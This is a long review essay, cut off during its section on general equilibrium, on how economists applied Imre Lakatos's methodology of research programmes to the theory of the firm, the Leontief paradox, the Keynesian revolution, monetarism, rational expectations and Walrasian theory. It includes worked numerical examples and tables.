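# The track record of Lakatosian appraisal in economics and psychology

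## The 1974 Nafplion appraisals: the theory of the firm and the Leontief paradox

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, proposed judging science by whole research programmes instead of single theories. He called his method the methodology of scientific research programmes and published its main statement in 1970. A research programme is a sequence of theories that share a hard core, the assumptions that members of the programme agree not to give up when a prediction fails. Around the core is a protective belt of assumptions that they may change. They also share a positive heuristic, a plan for which problems to take up and how to develop the belt.

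Newton's astronomy is a standard example. By the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws, which belong to the hard core, and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if changes of this kind predict novel facts, roughly facts that people did not know or expect before, and evidence confirms some of them. A programme is degenerating if its members only adjust it to fit facts they already know. Lakatos and his followers never agreed on exactly what makes a fact novel, and several later verdicts depend on the answer.

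Lakatos drew his own examples mainly from physics. From 1972 on, economists, psychologists and philosophers tried his method on other subjects. Economists first took it up as a group in September 1974, at a two-week conference in the Greek town of Nafplion. Spiro Latsis, who had studied under Lakatos at the London School of Economics, organised the conference, which had sessions on physics and on economics. Lakatos had died that February, but he had already recruited speakers. Leijonhufvud (1976), in *Schools, ‘revolutions’ and research programmes in economic theory*, remembered meeting him only once and leaving with detailed instructions for a paper. Lakatos thought philosophers of science should now study the social sciences, and he wanted economists to write the case studies.

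Latsis (1976) collected the economics papers in *Method and Appraisal in Economics*, eight essays on how to tell whether one economic theory improves on another. Latsis thought economists had few universally recognised theoretical achievements and little agreement on the standards for judging them. The economist Mark Blaug compared Lakatos with Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science known for his account of scientific revolutions, as guides to the history of economics. Latsis and Neil de Marchi each appraised a single line of theory. Latsis judged the standard theory of the firm to be degenerating, and de Marchi defended trade theorists who had ignored an awkward finding, the Leontief paradox.

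### Latsis on the theory of the firm

Latsis made his first attempt in *Situational determinism in economics* (1972) and returned to the subject in the opening essay of the Nafplion volume. The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki reviewed the argument and its aftermath in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006* (2006), where he wrote that Latsis was the first to show how Lakatos's scheme applies to an economic theory.

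"Situational determinism" was Latsis's name for the idea that a firm's circumstances fix what it does. A wheat farmer, for example, competes with thousands of others selling identical wheat, so a farmer who asks more than the market price sells nothing. If growing q tonnes costs q² + 100, the average cost per tonne is lowest at 10 tonnes, at 20. If new farmers can enter freely, they will do so as long as anyone is making money, and the price will fall to 20. At that price a farmer who grows 10 tonnes takes in 200 and spends 200. Growing 9 brings in 180 against costs of 181, and growing 11 brings in 220 against 221. Any other output also makes a loss, and a farmer who persists with it will be ruined.

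An economist who knows the price and the cost curve can therefore predict the farmer's output without knowing anything else about the farmer. Latsis called this a single-exit situation, in which the agent only reacts and has no room for decision or enterprise.

The hard core that Latsis identified, meaning the assumptions that members of the programme do not give up, was that firms maximise profit, have perfect information, and decide independently of one another. Under the positive heuristic, the plan for developing the theory, economists were to work out the conditions for equilibrium and then ask how the equilibrium shifts when an outside condition changes. The first model in the sequence was perfect competition, as in the wheat market. Monopolistic competition, which Edward Chamberlin developed in the early 1930s, came later. In this model each firm sells a slightly different product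 from its rivals, as soap makers do, and can raise its price without losing every customer.

The soap maker knows exactly how sales would respond to each price and wants the largest profit. In the standard case only one price delivers that profit, so the soap maker has no more real choice than the farmer. In Latsis's reading, the economists had changed one assumption in the protective belt, from identical products to differentiated ones, and had left the hard core unchanged.

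Lakatos allowed such a change if each new theory in the sequence predicted some novel fact (theoretical progress) and evidence confirmed some of those predictions (empirical progress). Latsis argued that monopolistic competition made no theoretical progress. The model gives definite predictions only when economists supply the demand and cost curves of individual firms, which they did not have. Without those data the model yielded no new prediction, so he concluded that the programme was degenerating.

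Latsis put forward economic behaviouralism as a rival to the standard theory. Behavioural economists study how managers gather information, what they settle for and how the firm handles conflict. They hold that a firm has several courses of action open to it, and that its choice depends on its people and procedures as well as the market. They therefore need psychology and organisation theory, which the standard theorist could ignore. Herbert Simon, the best-known advocate of this approach, contributed an essay to the Nafplion volume.

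Latsis called situational determinism degenerating and recommended behaviouralism, but he did not tell economists to switch. He granted that situational determinism could serve as a testing ground for mathematical techniques and could be used on some questions that behaviouralists could not answer. Behaviouralism was also still young. Nor did he have a rule from Lakatos for when to switch, since Lakatos thought scientists should in principle abandon degenerating programmes for progressive ones but never managed to say how long they could reasonably wait. Fritz Machlup, a veteran defender of the standard theory, disputed the diagnosis in the same journal in 1974, and Latsis answered him in 1976.

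The caution was wise, because monopolistic competition revived almost at once. In *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), Dixit and Stiglitz published a compact model of it to study whether a market would supply the socially best range of goods when large-scale production is cheaper, so that greater variety raises costs. The model spread far beyond that question. In Mäki's account, monopolistic competition combined with increasing returns became a fertile source of explanations in international trade, urban and regional economics, growth theory and development economics, and he thought a more generous appraisal might now be in order. Forty years later, the journal *Research in Economics* devoted a special issue to the model, which included Stiglitz's comment *Monopolistic competition, the Dixit–Stiglitz model, and economic analysis* (2017).

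Mäki himself noted that the term "monopolistic competition" may have changed meaning along the way, which complicates using the revival against Latsis's verdict. But the firms in the 1977 model still maximise profit, know the demand they face and decide independently. Latsis described these assumptions as the programme's hard core, so the revival belongs to the programme he had judged unfavourably.

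Latsis can be defended on a strict definition of novelty, under which only previously unknown facts count. Trade economists used the new models mainly to explain why similar countries sell each other similar goods, a pattern they had documented before 1977. On this definition, much of the later success only accommodated old facts, and Latsis's judgement could stand. Mäki suggested that economists do count it as an achievement to derive a familiar fact from standard theory in a new way, though he was unsure how much weight such achievements should have in appraisal. On that looser definition, Latsis was proved wrong within five years. The revival alone cannot settle which definition is right, and Lakatos himself held several at different times.

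Latsis's recommendation did better. Behavioural economics is now a distinct field whose practitioners use experiments, psychology and, lately, neuroscience to study how people decide. Theories of the firm have also multiplied, and many economists now write about contracts, ownership, transaction costs and the capabilities that firms build up. Mäki called Latsis's vision on this point "just right". Some of these theories are hard to class as behavioural, however. In agency theory, for example, the economist still derives what a manager does from the incentives in the contract, which is close to a single exit. Mäki added that economists moved in the direction Latsis favoured independently of his Lakatosian arguments. The change is therefore little evidence that his method works.

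There is also some doubt whether Latsis's verdict came from Lakatos's method, under which a programme is supposed to lose only to a rival that does better. Mäki pointed out that Latsis compared two programmes but measured progress only for situational determinism, and did not count the novel facts that behaviouralists had predicted. A count in 1972 might not have helped him, since a young programme with few people working on it has had little chance to predict anything. Mäki saw this as an awkward consequence of the method in general, because any programme that too few people work on will automatically be classed as degenerating.

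So Latsis must have preferred behaviouralism for some other reason. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, credited him with showing how strongly economists are driven to build fully deterministic models, but agreed with critics that he had argued for behaviouralism on grounds incompatible with Lakatos's method. A more realistic picture of managers may be a good reason to prefer a theory, but Lakatos gave no credit for realism until it led to predictions.

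### De Marchi on the Leontief paradox

De Marchi's essay concerned a theory of why countries trade. David Ricardo had explained trade by differences in the productivity of labour. The Swedish economists Eli Heckscher (1919) and Bertil Ohlin (1933) instead assumed that the physical conditions of production are the same everywhere, and traced trade to differences in how much labour and capital each country has. It follows that a country exports the goods whose production makes heavy use of whichever of the two it has in relative abundance, a result known as the Heckscher–Ohlin theorem.

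An example with two countries, two goods and two inputs shows the reasoning. Suppose that in both countries a unit of cloth takes 2 units of labour and 1 of capital, and a unit of steel takes 1 of labour and 2 of capital. Country A has plenty of labour, so the wage there is 1 and the rent on capital is 2. Country B has plenty of capital, so the wage there is 2 and the rent is 1. Competition keeps prices equal to costs. In A, cloth costs 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and steel costs 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. In B, cloth costs 5 and steel costs 4. Cloth is relatively cheap in A, so A exports cloth and B exports steel.

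The step from abundant labour to cheap labour is less secure than the rest of the argument. Country A may have many workers and still have expensive labour if its people have an especially strong taste for cloth, which raises demand for the workers who make it. Ohlin warned his readers about such differences in demand. The argument also requires perfect competition, and labour and capital that do not move between countries.

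After the Second World War almost everyone thought the United States was rich in capital, which meant that it should export capital-intensive goods and import labour-intensive ones. Wassily Leontief, an economist at Harvard, could check this because he had spent two decades building input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. With such a table he could count the steel in a tractor as well as the coal and ore used to make the steel. If A is the matrix of what each industry needs from the others per unit of its own output, and y is the list of goods that final buyers want, then total output x must satisfy x = Ax + y, and so x = (I − A)⁻¹y. Leontief applied this inverse to a 1947 table of about 200 industries and added up the capital and labour that each industry needed.

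Leontief had an input-output table for the United States but no usable one for its trading partners, so he compared a million dollars' worth of American exports with a million dollars' worth of "import replacements", the goods Americans would have had to make at home if they had stopped importing them. *Weaving Methodologies* (Bledin and Shewmake 2002), a study written by two economics graduates at Duke University, reproduces his figures. The last row of the table of figures shows capital divided by labour.

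| Per million dollars, 1947 | Exports | Import replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (dollars, 1947 prices) | 2,550,780 | 3,091,339 |
| Labour (man-years) | 182.313 | 170.004 |
| Capital per man-year (dollars) | about 13,990 | about 18,180 |

Import replacements needed about 30% more capital per man-year than exports did. On these figures the United States, the most capital-rich country in the world, was in effect exporting labour and importing capital. Economists call this result the Leontief paradox.

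When Leontief published the result in 1953, he suggested that American workers were about three times as productive as foreign ones. Counting each American worker as three would make the United States a labour-abundant country that trades as Heckscher and Ohlin would expect. In 1956 he sorted the labour by skill and found that exports used more highly skilled workers than import replacements did.

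De Marchi sorted trade economists' responses into four kinds. Some attacked Leontief's work, either because he had left out natural resources and human capital (workers' skills and training) or because 1947, so soon after the war, was an odd year. Others worked out the special conditions under which the theorem would still hold. A third group began building a new theory of trade to replace it. The fourth, Paul Samuelson and the economists around him, carried on as before.

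De Marchi judged Samuelson by Lakatos's rule, which says that scientists may rationally keep a theory that seems refuted so long as its programme goes on predicting novel facts. A rule that rejected any theory contradicted by a fact would have condemned Samuelson. De Marchi described an Ohlin–Samuelson programme in which the two-input model was only the first in a sequence that Ohlin had planned, all tied together by one theory of how prices depend on each other. Later models would add taxes, tariffs and transport costs, economies of scale, consumer preferences, differing conditions of production, movement of labour and capital, and imperfect competition. Everyone in the programme knew that the first model was too simple. De Marchi judged the programme progressive and concluded that it was "entirely proper" for Leontief's finding not to decide the direction of research.

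That conclusion depends on the claim of progress. A plan made in advance answers the charge that economists invented each new complication merely to escape a bad result. But De Marchi also needed novel facts that the later models had predicted and trade data then confirmed, and Bledin and Shewmake's retelling gives the plan far more prominence than any such fact. In 1962, Charles Kindleberger had taken Leontief's result at face value, as showing that the theorem was wrong.

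Bledin and Shewmake thought de Marchi's account was limited, though not mistaken, because it covered programmes and left out the people and the tools. They proposed that Samuelson's circle ignored the paradox because it could not have challenged the organisation behind it: the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Air Force, Harvard's computers and a 1947 table that took 50,000 punch cards. This is hard to reconcile with de Marchi's list, which includes many economists who attacked Leontief's data and methods without Air Force support.

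Their other explanation is more persuasive. Samuelson and his colleagues never had much confidence in the simple model as a description of the world, so a finding against it mattered little to them. But this raises a problem for de Marchi. If economists regard every early model in a sequence as a sketch, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the sequence.

Later work did not fully vindicate either Leontief's critics or his defenders. In 1980 Edward Leamer argued that Leontief had made the wrong comparison. Counting the capital and labour embodied in traded goods, the United States was a net exporter of both in 1947, and a comparison of American production with American consumption showed that the country was capital-rich after all. In 1987 Leamer and two colleagues tested the theory on many countries and inputs and found that it predicted the direction of trade poorly. Samuelson's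 indifference to the 1953 figures looks more defensible in light of the 1980 paper, but the 1987 results make the programme look worse. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis (2005), in *A Review of Kuhnian and Lakatosian “Explanations” in Economics*, list further appraisals of trade theory from 1992 and 1994.

Ohlin's list of things to add included economies of scale and imperfect competition. When trade economists finally added them, they largely used the Dixit–Stiglitz model of monopolistic competition. Latsis had treated monopolistic competition as the degenerate end of one programme, while in de Marchi's scheme the same idea was a planned step in a progressive one. Neither man could have seen this overlap in 1976. Whether it counts for or against anyone depends on where the appraiser draws the boundary between programmes, and Lakatos gave little guidance on that.

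### Doubts inside the volume, and a complaint from outside

Some of the contributors had misgivings about the exercise. John Hicks, who shared the 1972 Nobel prize in economics, agreed that economics has had revolutions and that they are worth studying, but in *‘Revolutions’ in economics* (1976) he thought they mean something different there. Astronomers have no working use for Ptolemy's system, in which the sun circles the earth, but economists cannot leave their past behind in this way. Hicks thought economics uses its own history more as art or philosophy does than as science does. If he was right, calling a theory "degenerating" gives economists weak guidance, because they may have good reason to return to it, as Dixit and Stiglitz did when they gave Chamberlin's monopolistic competition a new form more than forty years after it appeared.

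Leijonhufvud, who had reinterpreted Keynes in the 1960s, wrote the paper that Lakatos had asked for. He began by remarking that philosophers had built their theories of scientific growth without case studies from the social sciences, so economists were unsure what they could learn from those theories. He was also uneasy that Lakatos's followers moved back and forth between describing what scientists did and saying what they ought to have done, which he called a "drunkard's walk". He could not tell whether an episode in economics that made no sense in Lakatos's terms should count as a refutation of Lakatos.

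Douglas Hands, Archibald and Agassi reviewed the volume in *Review Symposium* in 1979. Hands, then at Indiana University, thought most of the contributors had missed something basic, because they wrote as if a test compared a theory with hard facts. Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos built on, had denied that such facts exist. He held that every observation depends on some theory, about instruments for example, and that scientists must decide which statements to treat as settled for a test. Lakatos kept this role for decisions. Hands found the hard-facts view in Blaug's summary of Popper and in T. W. Hutchison's defence of Popper. Hicks and Hutchison both worried that economists lack the data for Popper's kind of test, and wrote as though physicists did not face the same difficulty.

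Leontief's result illustrates Hands's point, though Hands did not use it. Leontief reached the 30% figure, which looks like a plain fact about American trade, by assuming that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. To read it as a test of the theorem, he also had to assume that foreigners produce as Americans do, so an economist who rejects either assumption has no paradox to explain.

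Hands extended the point to histories of science, which Lakatos held are also theory-laden because historians choose and describe episodes with some idea of good science already in mind. Hands saw what Leijonhufvud took for a drunkard's walk as a direct consequence of the method. In his view, an economist could not consistently use Lakatos to appraise theories while treating the history of economics as a neutral record for checking Lakatos. This is a fair reading of Lakatos, but it makes his method harder to test. If Latsis's critics cannot simply point to the later history of monopolistic competition, they need some other way to show that he was wrong, and Hands did not offer one that an economist could readily apply.

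He did exempt the two case studies from his harshest criticism. Latsis and de Marchi, along with A. W. Coats, had "tactfully" avoided the inconsistencies, though they never explained the role of decision. Hands admired the book overall, and wrote that Lakatosian work on economics had gone directly from nonexistence to a "progressive" period. That period lasted until a 1989 conference on Capri, where most participants turned against the method.

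## The Keynesian revolution: one episode, opposite verdicts

Economists argued longer over the appraisal of the Keynesian revolution than over any other that followed Nafplion. Lakatos had wanted someone to examine the episode, and he commissioned a paper from Leijonhufvud to retell it for readers who were mostly not economists. In his own Nafplion essay, Mark Blaug judged Keynes's programme progressive. Wade Hands, who had reviewed the Nafplion volume, disagreed in 1985. Blaug answered him, Hands replied in 1990, and economists were still taking sides in 2012.

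### What Keynes changed

Before the 1930s most economists expected a market economy to return to full employment if governments left it alone. Pilling (1986) recounted in *The Crisis of Keynesian Economics* that when unemployment lasted, they usually blamed flaws in particular markets, especially wages that would not fall. If wages fell, employers would find it worthwhile to hire the idle workers. Economists also thought saving did no harm, because when people spend less, banks have more to lend, interest rates drop, and firms borrow to build factories. Total spending stays the same, and workers move from one kind of job to another.

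Keynes denied this in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He argued that people's saving depends mainly on their income, and that firms' investment depends on guesses about a very uncertain future. If firms lose confidence, they may not invest more even when the interest rate falls. Income then falls until people are so much poorer that they save no more than firms want to invest. The economy can stay in that position for years, with many people unable to find work at the going wage. Cutting wages may not help, because workers who earn less also buy less.

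The multiplier measures how much total income changes when spending changes. Suppose a government borrows £100 million to build roads, and people spend 60p of every extra pound they receive. The road builders earn £100 million and spend £60 million of it. The people who receive the £60 million spend £36 million, the next group spends £21.6 million, and so on. The total is 100 + 60 + 36 + 21.6 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250, so the multiplier is 2.5. People save 40% of the extra £250 million, or £100 million, which is what the government borrowed. Likewise, a £100 million cut in private investment lowers income by £250 million. These figures assume idle workers and factories. When everyone already has a job, extra spending mostly raises prices.

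In the 1920s British Treasury officials argued that when the government borrows money for public works, private firms can no longer borrow it. On that view public works replace other projects of the same value, and the multiplier is zero. By the 1960s Keynes's view had become the official one. Harman (1996), a Marxist critic, recalled economists claiming that Keynes had given their subject its first explanation of slumps and shown governments how to prevent them.

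### Blaug's case and Hands's objections

In 1976 Blaug placed uncertainty about the future in the hard core of Keynes's programme. He credited the programme with predicting a novel fact, that competitive market economies chronically produce unemployment. Earlier economists could explain unemployment too, but Blaug thought they did so by patching their theory after the event. He concluded that the economists who went over to Keynes after 1936 acted rationally, because they left a degenerating programme for a progressive one.

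Blaug also made a much bolder claim, which Andrea Salanti, an economist at Bergamo, quoted in full in *Two short essays on Mark Blaug's last intellectual battles* (2012). Blaug could think of no clear case in which outside pressures had led economists to reject a strong idea or accept a weak one. He therefore held that a rational reconstruction, a history retold to show which choices were reasonable by Lakatos's method, would explain virtually every success and failure in economics. Keynes's success is a hard test of that claim because he offered governments a reason to spend in the middle of a slump.

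Hands attacked both parts of the argument in *Second Thoughts on Lakatos* (1985). According to Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, his main point was that Keynes had built his theory using many of the facts he "predicted". Hands also thought that Keynes owed his success more to social factors than to empirical content, and that the demand for novel facts was too rigid for economics. In *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology* (1993), he added that economists do not agree on how to recognise involuntary unemployment, so a critic can always reply that the people out of work were "not really" involuntarily unemployed.

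Blaug replied in *Second Thoughts on the Keynesian Revolution*, which appeared in Italian in 1987 and in English at the start of the 1990s. This time he relied on the prediction that the multiplier is greater than one. This was a better choice because the multiplier, unlike unemployment, was not visible to casual observers. In 1990 Hands restated his view that Lakatos's idea of progress was too narrow for economics. But by 1993 he listed Blaug's paper among the few well-researched cases in which economists seem to have found novel facts, depending on how novelty is defined.

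### Four definitions, two facts

Lakatos and his followers used "novel" in four ways. The table applies each of them to Blaug's two facts.

| A fact is novel if … | Chronic unemployment | Multiplier above one |
|---|---|---|
| nobody knew it when the theory appeared | No | Yes if the theory dates from 1931, unclear if it dates from 1936 |
| the theorist did not use it to build the theory | No | Yes, with a reservation |
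| the rival theory ruled it out or made it unlikely | Disputed | Yes |
| the new theory gives a familiar fact a new description | Yes | Does not apply |

Chronic unemployment was well known by 1936. More than one insured British worker in ten had been out of work in almost every year since 1921, and Keynes wrote his book largely to explain why. Hands is therefore right on the first two definitions. The third depends on what older economists' theory ruled out. It ruled out lasting unemployment in an economy with flexible wages, but British wages were not very flexible, so those economists could accept the figures and keep their theory. Only the fourth definition clearly supports Blaug, because Keynes redescribed a familiar fact, which others had described as friction in the labour market, as a state in which a whole economy can settle.

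The multiplier does much better. Economists who accepted the Treasury's argument expected a value of zero, so a value above one contradicted them. The first definition is harder to apply, because the verdict depends on when the programme began. Richard Kahn, a young colleague of Keynes at Cambridge, published the multiplier in 1931, before anyone had good figures for its size. Keynes estimated the American multiplier at about 2.5 in the *General Theory* (1936). An appraiser who starts the programme with Kahn can say that the theory came before the fact, while one who starts it in 1936 finds both in the same book.

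The reservation in the second row concerns how Keynes reached the result. He assumed that people spend part of any extra income and save the rest. If government borrowing does not crowd out private spending, a multiplier above one then follows by arithmetic. Keynes could make the assumption without knowing any measured multiplier, so the fact passes. But the prediction is quite weak, because a multiplier of 1.1 or 5 would confirm it. Hands complained in 1993 that economists often predict only whether a quantity will rise or fall, which makes success easy. Predicting a multiplier above one is a little more demanding.

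Lakatos also required evidence to confirm some of the novel predictions. American unemployment fell from nearly 15% in 1940 to little more than 1% in 1944, while the government spent enormous sums on the war, and many economists took this as proof that Keynes was right. The test is not clean, because the armed forces also took millions of men out of the labour market. Later estimates are less favourable to Blaug. Valerie Ramey, an American economist, surveyed the research on government purchases in 2019 and found that most estimates of the multiplier were at or below one. A Keynesian can answer that many of these estimates come from years without mass unemployment, when Keynes would have expected a small multiplier.

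Some of Keynes's predictions were wrong, as Bruce Caldwell, another economist who wrote about method, objected to Blaug in 1991. In one well-known example, Keynes expected a country to save a larger share of its income as it grew richer. In the 1940s Simon Kuznets compiled American figures going back to 1869, which showed a roughly constant share. This failed prediction was Keynes's most novel on the strictest definition of novelty, because nobody had the data in 1936.

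### Who won?

Salanti thought Blaug was "essentially right" against Hands, and that he had shown the programme to be progressive at least in the 1930s and 1940s. Salanti did not go through the facts one by one, and limiting the claim to those two decades leaves out the later multiplier estimates and the inflation of the 1970s. McGovern (1995), in *On a maze of second thoughts*, reviewed the same dispute and wrote of the "failure to find" novel facts in Keynesian macroeconomics. She concluded that students of economic method should adopt the kind of inquiry Thomas Kuhn favoured and study what economists actually do. The textbook author Richard Lipsey had called Keynesian macroeconomics still progressive as late as 1981, and credited it with strong predictions and a good track record.

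Hands seems to have won the argument about unemployment, and Blaug seems to have had the stronger case on the multiplier in its early years. This doesn't settle whether the programme as a whole was progressive, because Lakatos never said how many confirmed predictions make up for a failed one.

In 1991 Blaug separated two claims that he had run together in 1976. The first was that programmes should be judged by whether they predict more than their rivals, and the second was that scientists have in fact chosen programmes this way. He kept the first but now thought the second largely false for economics. This weakens his earlier account of the economists who converted after 1936, since he could no longer assume that the predictions had persuaded them. Separating the claims also weakens Hands's point about social factors, because a programme can predict novel facts even if economists joined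 it in response to the Depression. By 2001, Salanti noted, Blaug had given up rational reconstructions altogether and was urging historians of economics to reconstruct the past in its own terms.

### Cross on monetarism

Hartropp's (1985) Southampton doctoral thesis, *Economic methodology*, appraised the Keynesians together with two rival schools, the monetarists and the new classical economists. He found Lakatos's framework very useful for describing their dispute, but to prescribe what economists should do, he proposed what he called "tolerant criticism" instead.

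Monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, held that the growth of the money supply governs inflation. Rod Cross appraised their programme in the *Economic Journal* in 1982. He began with the Duhem–Quine problem, which is that nobody can test a theory on its own. To draw a prediction from a theory, scientists also need auxiliary hypotheses, extra assumptions about such things as instruments and conditions. If the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together predict a result that does not occur, then the theory or at least one of the hypotheses is false, but logic alone is not enough to determine which.

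Suppose money grows by 10% and output by 2% in a year. If people hold a constant amount of money relative to their incomes, prices should rise by about 8%. If prices rise by only 4%, a monetarist can give up the theory, or say that people chose to hold more money that year or that the statisticians counted the wrong things as money. Because a monetarist can explain away a failed prediction in this way, Cross judged the whole sequence of monetarist theories, modifying Lakatos's method somewhat to do so. According to Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, he measured empirical content, which for Lakatos meant the range of observations that a theory rules out. Cross found that monetarism gained content from 1953 to 1973 and then degenerated, both theoretically and empirically, until 1981.

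The best-known monetarist success fits the earlier period. In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment permanently by accepting somewhat higher inflation. Friedman denied this in a lecture in December 1967. Suppose inflation holds steady when unemployment is 5%, and each point below that adds one point to the inflation people already expect. A government that keeps unemployment at 3% gets 2% inflation in the first year. Workers then expect 2% and ask for higher wages to match, so inflation reaches 4% in the second year and 6% in the third. High inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s bore out Friedman's argument.

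This prediction was novel under each of the first three definitions in the table. Friedman made it before the event, did not build his theory from it, and contradicted his rivals. But the credit does not belong to monetarism alone, because Edmund Phelps, who was not a monetarist, independently reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

Others also disputed Cross's verdict on the later years. By the 1980s most economists who had studied the matter statistically thought that the amount of money people want to hold had become unstable, which would remove the auxiliary hypothesis that monetarists most needed. The British economist Tim Congdon disagreed, mainly on evidence from the United Kingdom. Hands added that testing the link between money and prices may change what people expect, so the same test may give a different answer next time.

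### Maddock on rational expectations

In the 1970s the new classical economists focused on expectations. Under rational expectations, people use all the information they have, including what they know about government policy, so they do not keep making the same mistake. In the example above, workers who understand the government's plan expect the extra inflation before it arrives. They ask for higher wages at once, and unemployment stays at 5% however high inflation goes, unless the inflation takes them by surprise. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace concluded in 1975 that a central bank following a known rule cannot steer employment.

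Rodney Maddock appraised this programme in *Rational Expectations Macrotheory* (1984), subtitled a case study in "program adjustment". He concluded that since the mid-1970s it had developed as Lakatos described, and he returned to the subject in 1991. Hands thought that Maddock's paper, like Blaug's, possibly identified genuine novel facts, again depending on how these are defined.

The Sargent–Wallace prediction is probably the strongest candidate, because it contradicted both the Keynesians and Friedman, who thought that a government could lower unemployment for a while. Robert Barro supported it in 1977 by finding that only unexpected growth in the American money supply moved unemployment, but in 1982 Frederic Mishkin found that expected growth mattered too. By Lakatos's rules, the programme had made theoretical progress, but its empirical progress was in doubt before Maddock's paper came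 out.

Stanley Fischer showed in 1977 that a central bank can still affect employment if workers sign wage contracts two years ahead, even when everyone has rational expectations. An appraiser could treat Fischer's contracts as a change in the protective belt of the rational expectations programme, made to deal with a bad prediction. Most economists class him with the Keynesians, who borrowed rational expectations from their opponents. How he is classified affects the verdict, because if Fischer belongs to the rational expectations programme, that programme also gets credit for his model's correct predictions.

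### Hoover on the new classical school

Kevin Hoover's *Scientific Research Program or Tribe?* (1990), written for the 1989 conference on Capri, takes up this problem of membership. Hoover meant to appraise Lakatos and the new classical economists together, and he concluded that no fixed set of hard-core assumptions characterises the new classical school. His objection is more basic than Hands's, because an appraiser has to know which theories belong to a programme before counting its novel facts.

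The school's history supports him. In the early 1970s Robert Lucas explained booms and slumps by the mistakes people make about prices when the money supply changes unexpectedly. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, whom economists usually put in the same school, explained them by changes in productivity, with almost no role for money. The two accounts mainly have rational expectations in common, and Fischer accepted that as well. *Confirming Robinson's Statement?*, a Lakatosian study of Keynes and his early followers, treats schools as independent programmes when their differences arise from their cores, but nobody can apply that rule to a school without a stable core.

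Lucas and Sargent offered something like a core in 1978, at a conference sponsored by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics*, a post on the blog Uneasy Money, recounts that they attacked Keynes most harshly for giving up two older postulates, that markets clear and that people act in their own interest. *Microfoundational Programs* (Hoover, 2009) quotes an earlier passage in which Lucas wrote that Keynes had freed a generation of economists from "the discipline imposed by equilibrium theory".

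A defender of Lakatos could take those two postulates as the hard core. Lucas, Sargent, Kydland and Prescott all kept them, and Fischer dropped the first. But economists before Keynes held them too, so the programme would not have begun in the 1970s. Maddock's progressive programme would then be a late stage of the one that, according to Blaug, was degenerating in 1936.

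## General equilibrium theory: appraising a mathematical programme

Lucas and Sargent's two postulates, that markets clear and that people act in their own interest, are also the basis of general equilibrium theory, in which economists ask whether a single set of prices could balance supply and demand in every market at once. The French economist Léon Walras posed the question in 1874, and by the 1960s the mathematical answer had become the most prestigious work in economics. It is an awkward case for Lakatos's method because the economists working on it spent decades proving theorems and predicted very little. In the 1980s Roy Weintraub, an economist at Duke University, argued that the theory nevertheless belonged to a progressive programme, while Blaug thought the programme was degenerating.

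### Prices that balance every market

Economists often study one market at a time, which can mislead them when markets affect each other. If oil becomes more expensive, some households switch to coal, coal miners earn more, and the miners spend part of the extra on goods that require oil to produce. Walras therefore wrote equations for all the markets together and looked for prices that would solve them all.

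Suppose a farmer has 20 loaves and a fisher has 10 fish, and each spends half of any income on bread and half on fish. A fish costs one coin. If a loaf also costs one coin, the farmer has 20 coins' worth of goods and the fisher 10, so together they want 15 loaves and 15 fish, which leaves 5 loaves unsold and a shortage of 5 fish. If a loaf costs half a coin, each has 10 coins' worth and wants 10 loaves and 5 fish, so this one price balances both markets.

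With thousands of goods, nobody can find the prices that balance supply and demand by trial, and it is not obvious that such prices exist. Walras had as many equations as unknown prices, but that does not guarantee a meaningful solution. For example, the equations x + y = 1 and x − y = 3 give y = −1, which makes no sense as a price. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, and separately Lionel McKenzie, proved that balancing prices exist under certain conditions, including that no firm is large enough to influence prices and that firms do not become more efficient as they grow. One version of the proof uses a rule that takes any list of prices and returns a new list, with higher relative prices for goods in short supply. A theorem in topology guarantees that some list comes back unchanged. At those prices nothing can be in short supply, since the rule would then have altered them.

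To calculate the prices for a real economy, an economist would need to know everyone's tastes and every firm's production methods. The proof also leaves open whether an economy would ever reach such prices, and in 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an example in which prices circle the equilibrium forever. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu then showed in 1973 and 1974 that total demand can follow almost any pattern even if every individual chooses consistently. For instance, a rise in the price of bread makes the farmer richer, who may then eat more of it.

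Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that general equilibrium theory rules out some observations when economists know individual incomes as well as prices. Many economists therefore went slightly too far in concluding that the theory cannot yield falsifiable results about the economy as a whole, a conclusion that *“Rise and Fall” of the Walrasian Program in Economics* (Kirtchik and Boldyrev 2023) recounts. But nobody had a test like Brown and Matzkin's when Weintraub and his critics were arguing in the 1980s.

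### Weintraub's hard core

Philosophers had asked whether general equilibrium analysis was a theory, a research programme or only a branch of applied mathematics, and whether it wasted intellectual resources. Weintraub took up these questions in an article, *Appraising General Equilibrium Analysis* (1985), and a book, *General equilibrium analysis* (1985). He answered that the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie model expresses the hard core of a larger programme, which he called neo-Walrasian.

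Weintraub's core had six propositions, which Weiss (2002) reproduced in *The Best Way to do Economics*, a Duke thesis that Weintraub supervised. The table restates them more plainly, beside objections from the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the historian of economics Roger Backhouse. The Brazilian economist Ricardo Martini collected these objections in *Um Ensaio sobre os Programas de Pesquisa Lakatosianos* (2014).

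| Weintraub's proposition | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Economic agents exist | Hausman: other schools accept this too |
| 2. Agents prefer some outcomes to others | Hausman: other schools accept this too |
| 3. Each agent independently does the best it can within its limits | None |
| 4. Agents choose in markets that affect one another | Hausman: other schools accept this too |
| 5. Agents know everything relevant | Backhouse: members also study agents with imperfect information |
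| 6. Outcomes are coordinated, so economists must discuss them in terms of equilibrium | Backhouse: members also study markets that fail to balance in the short run |

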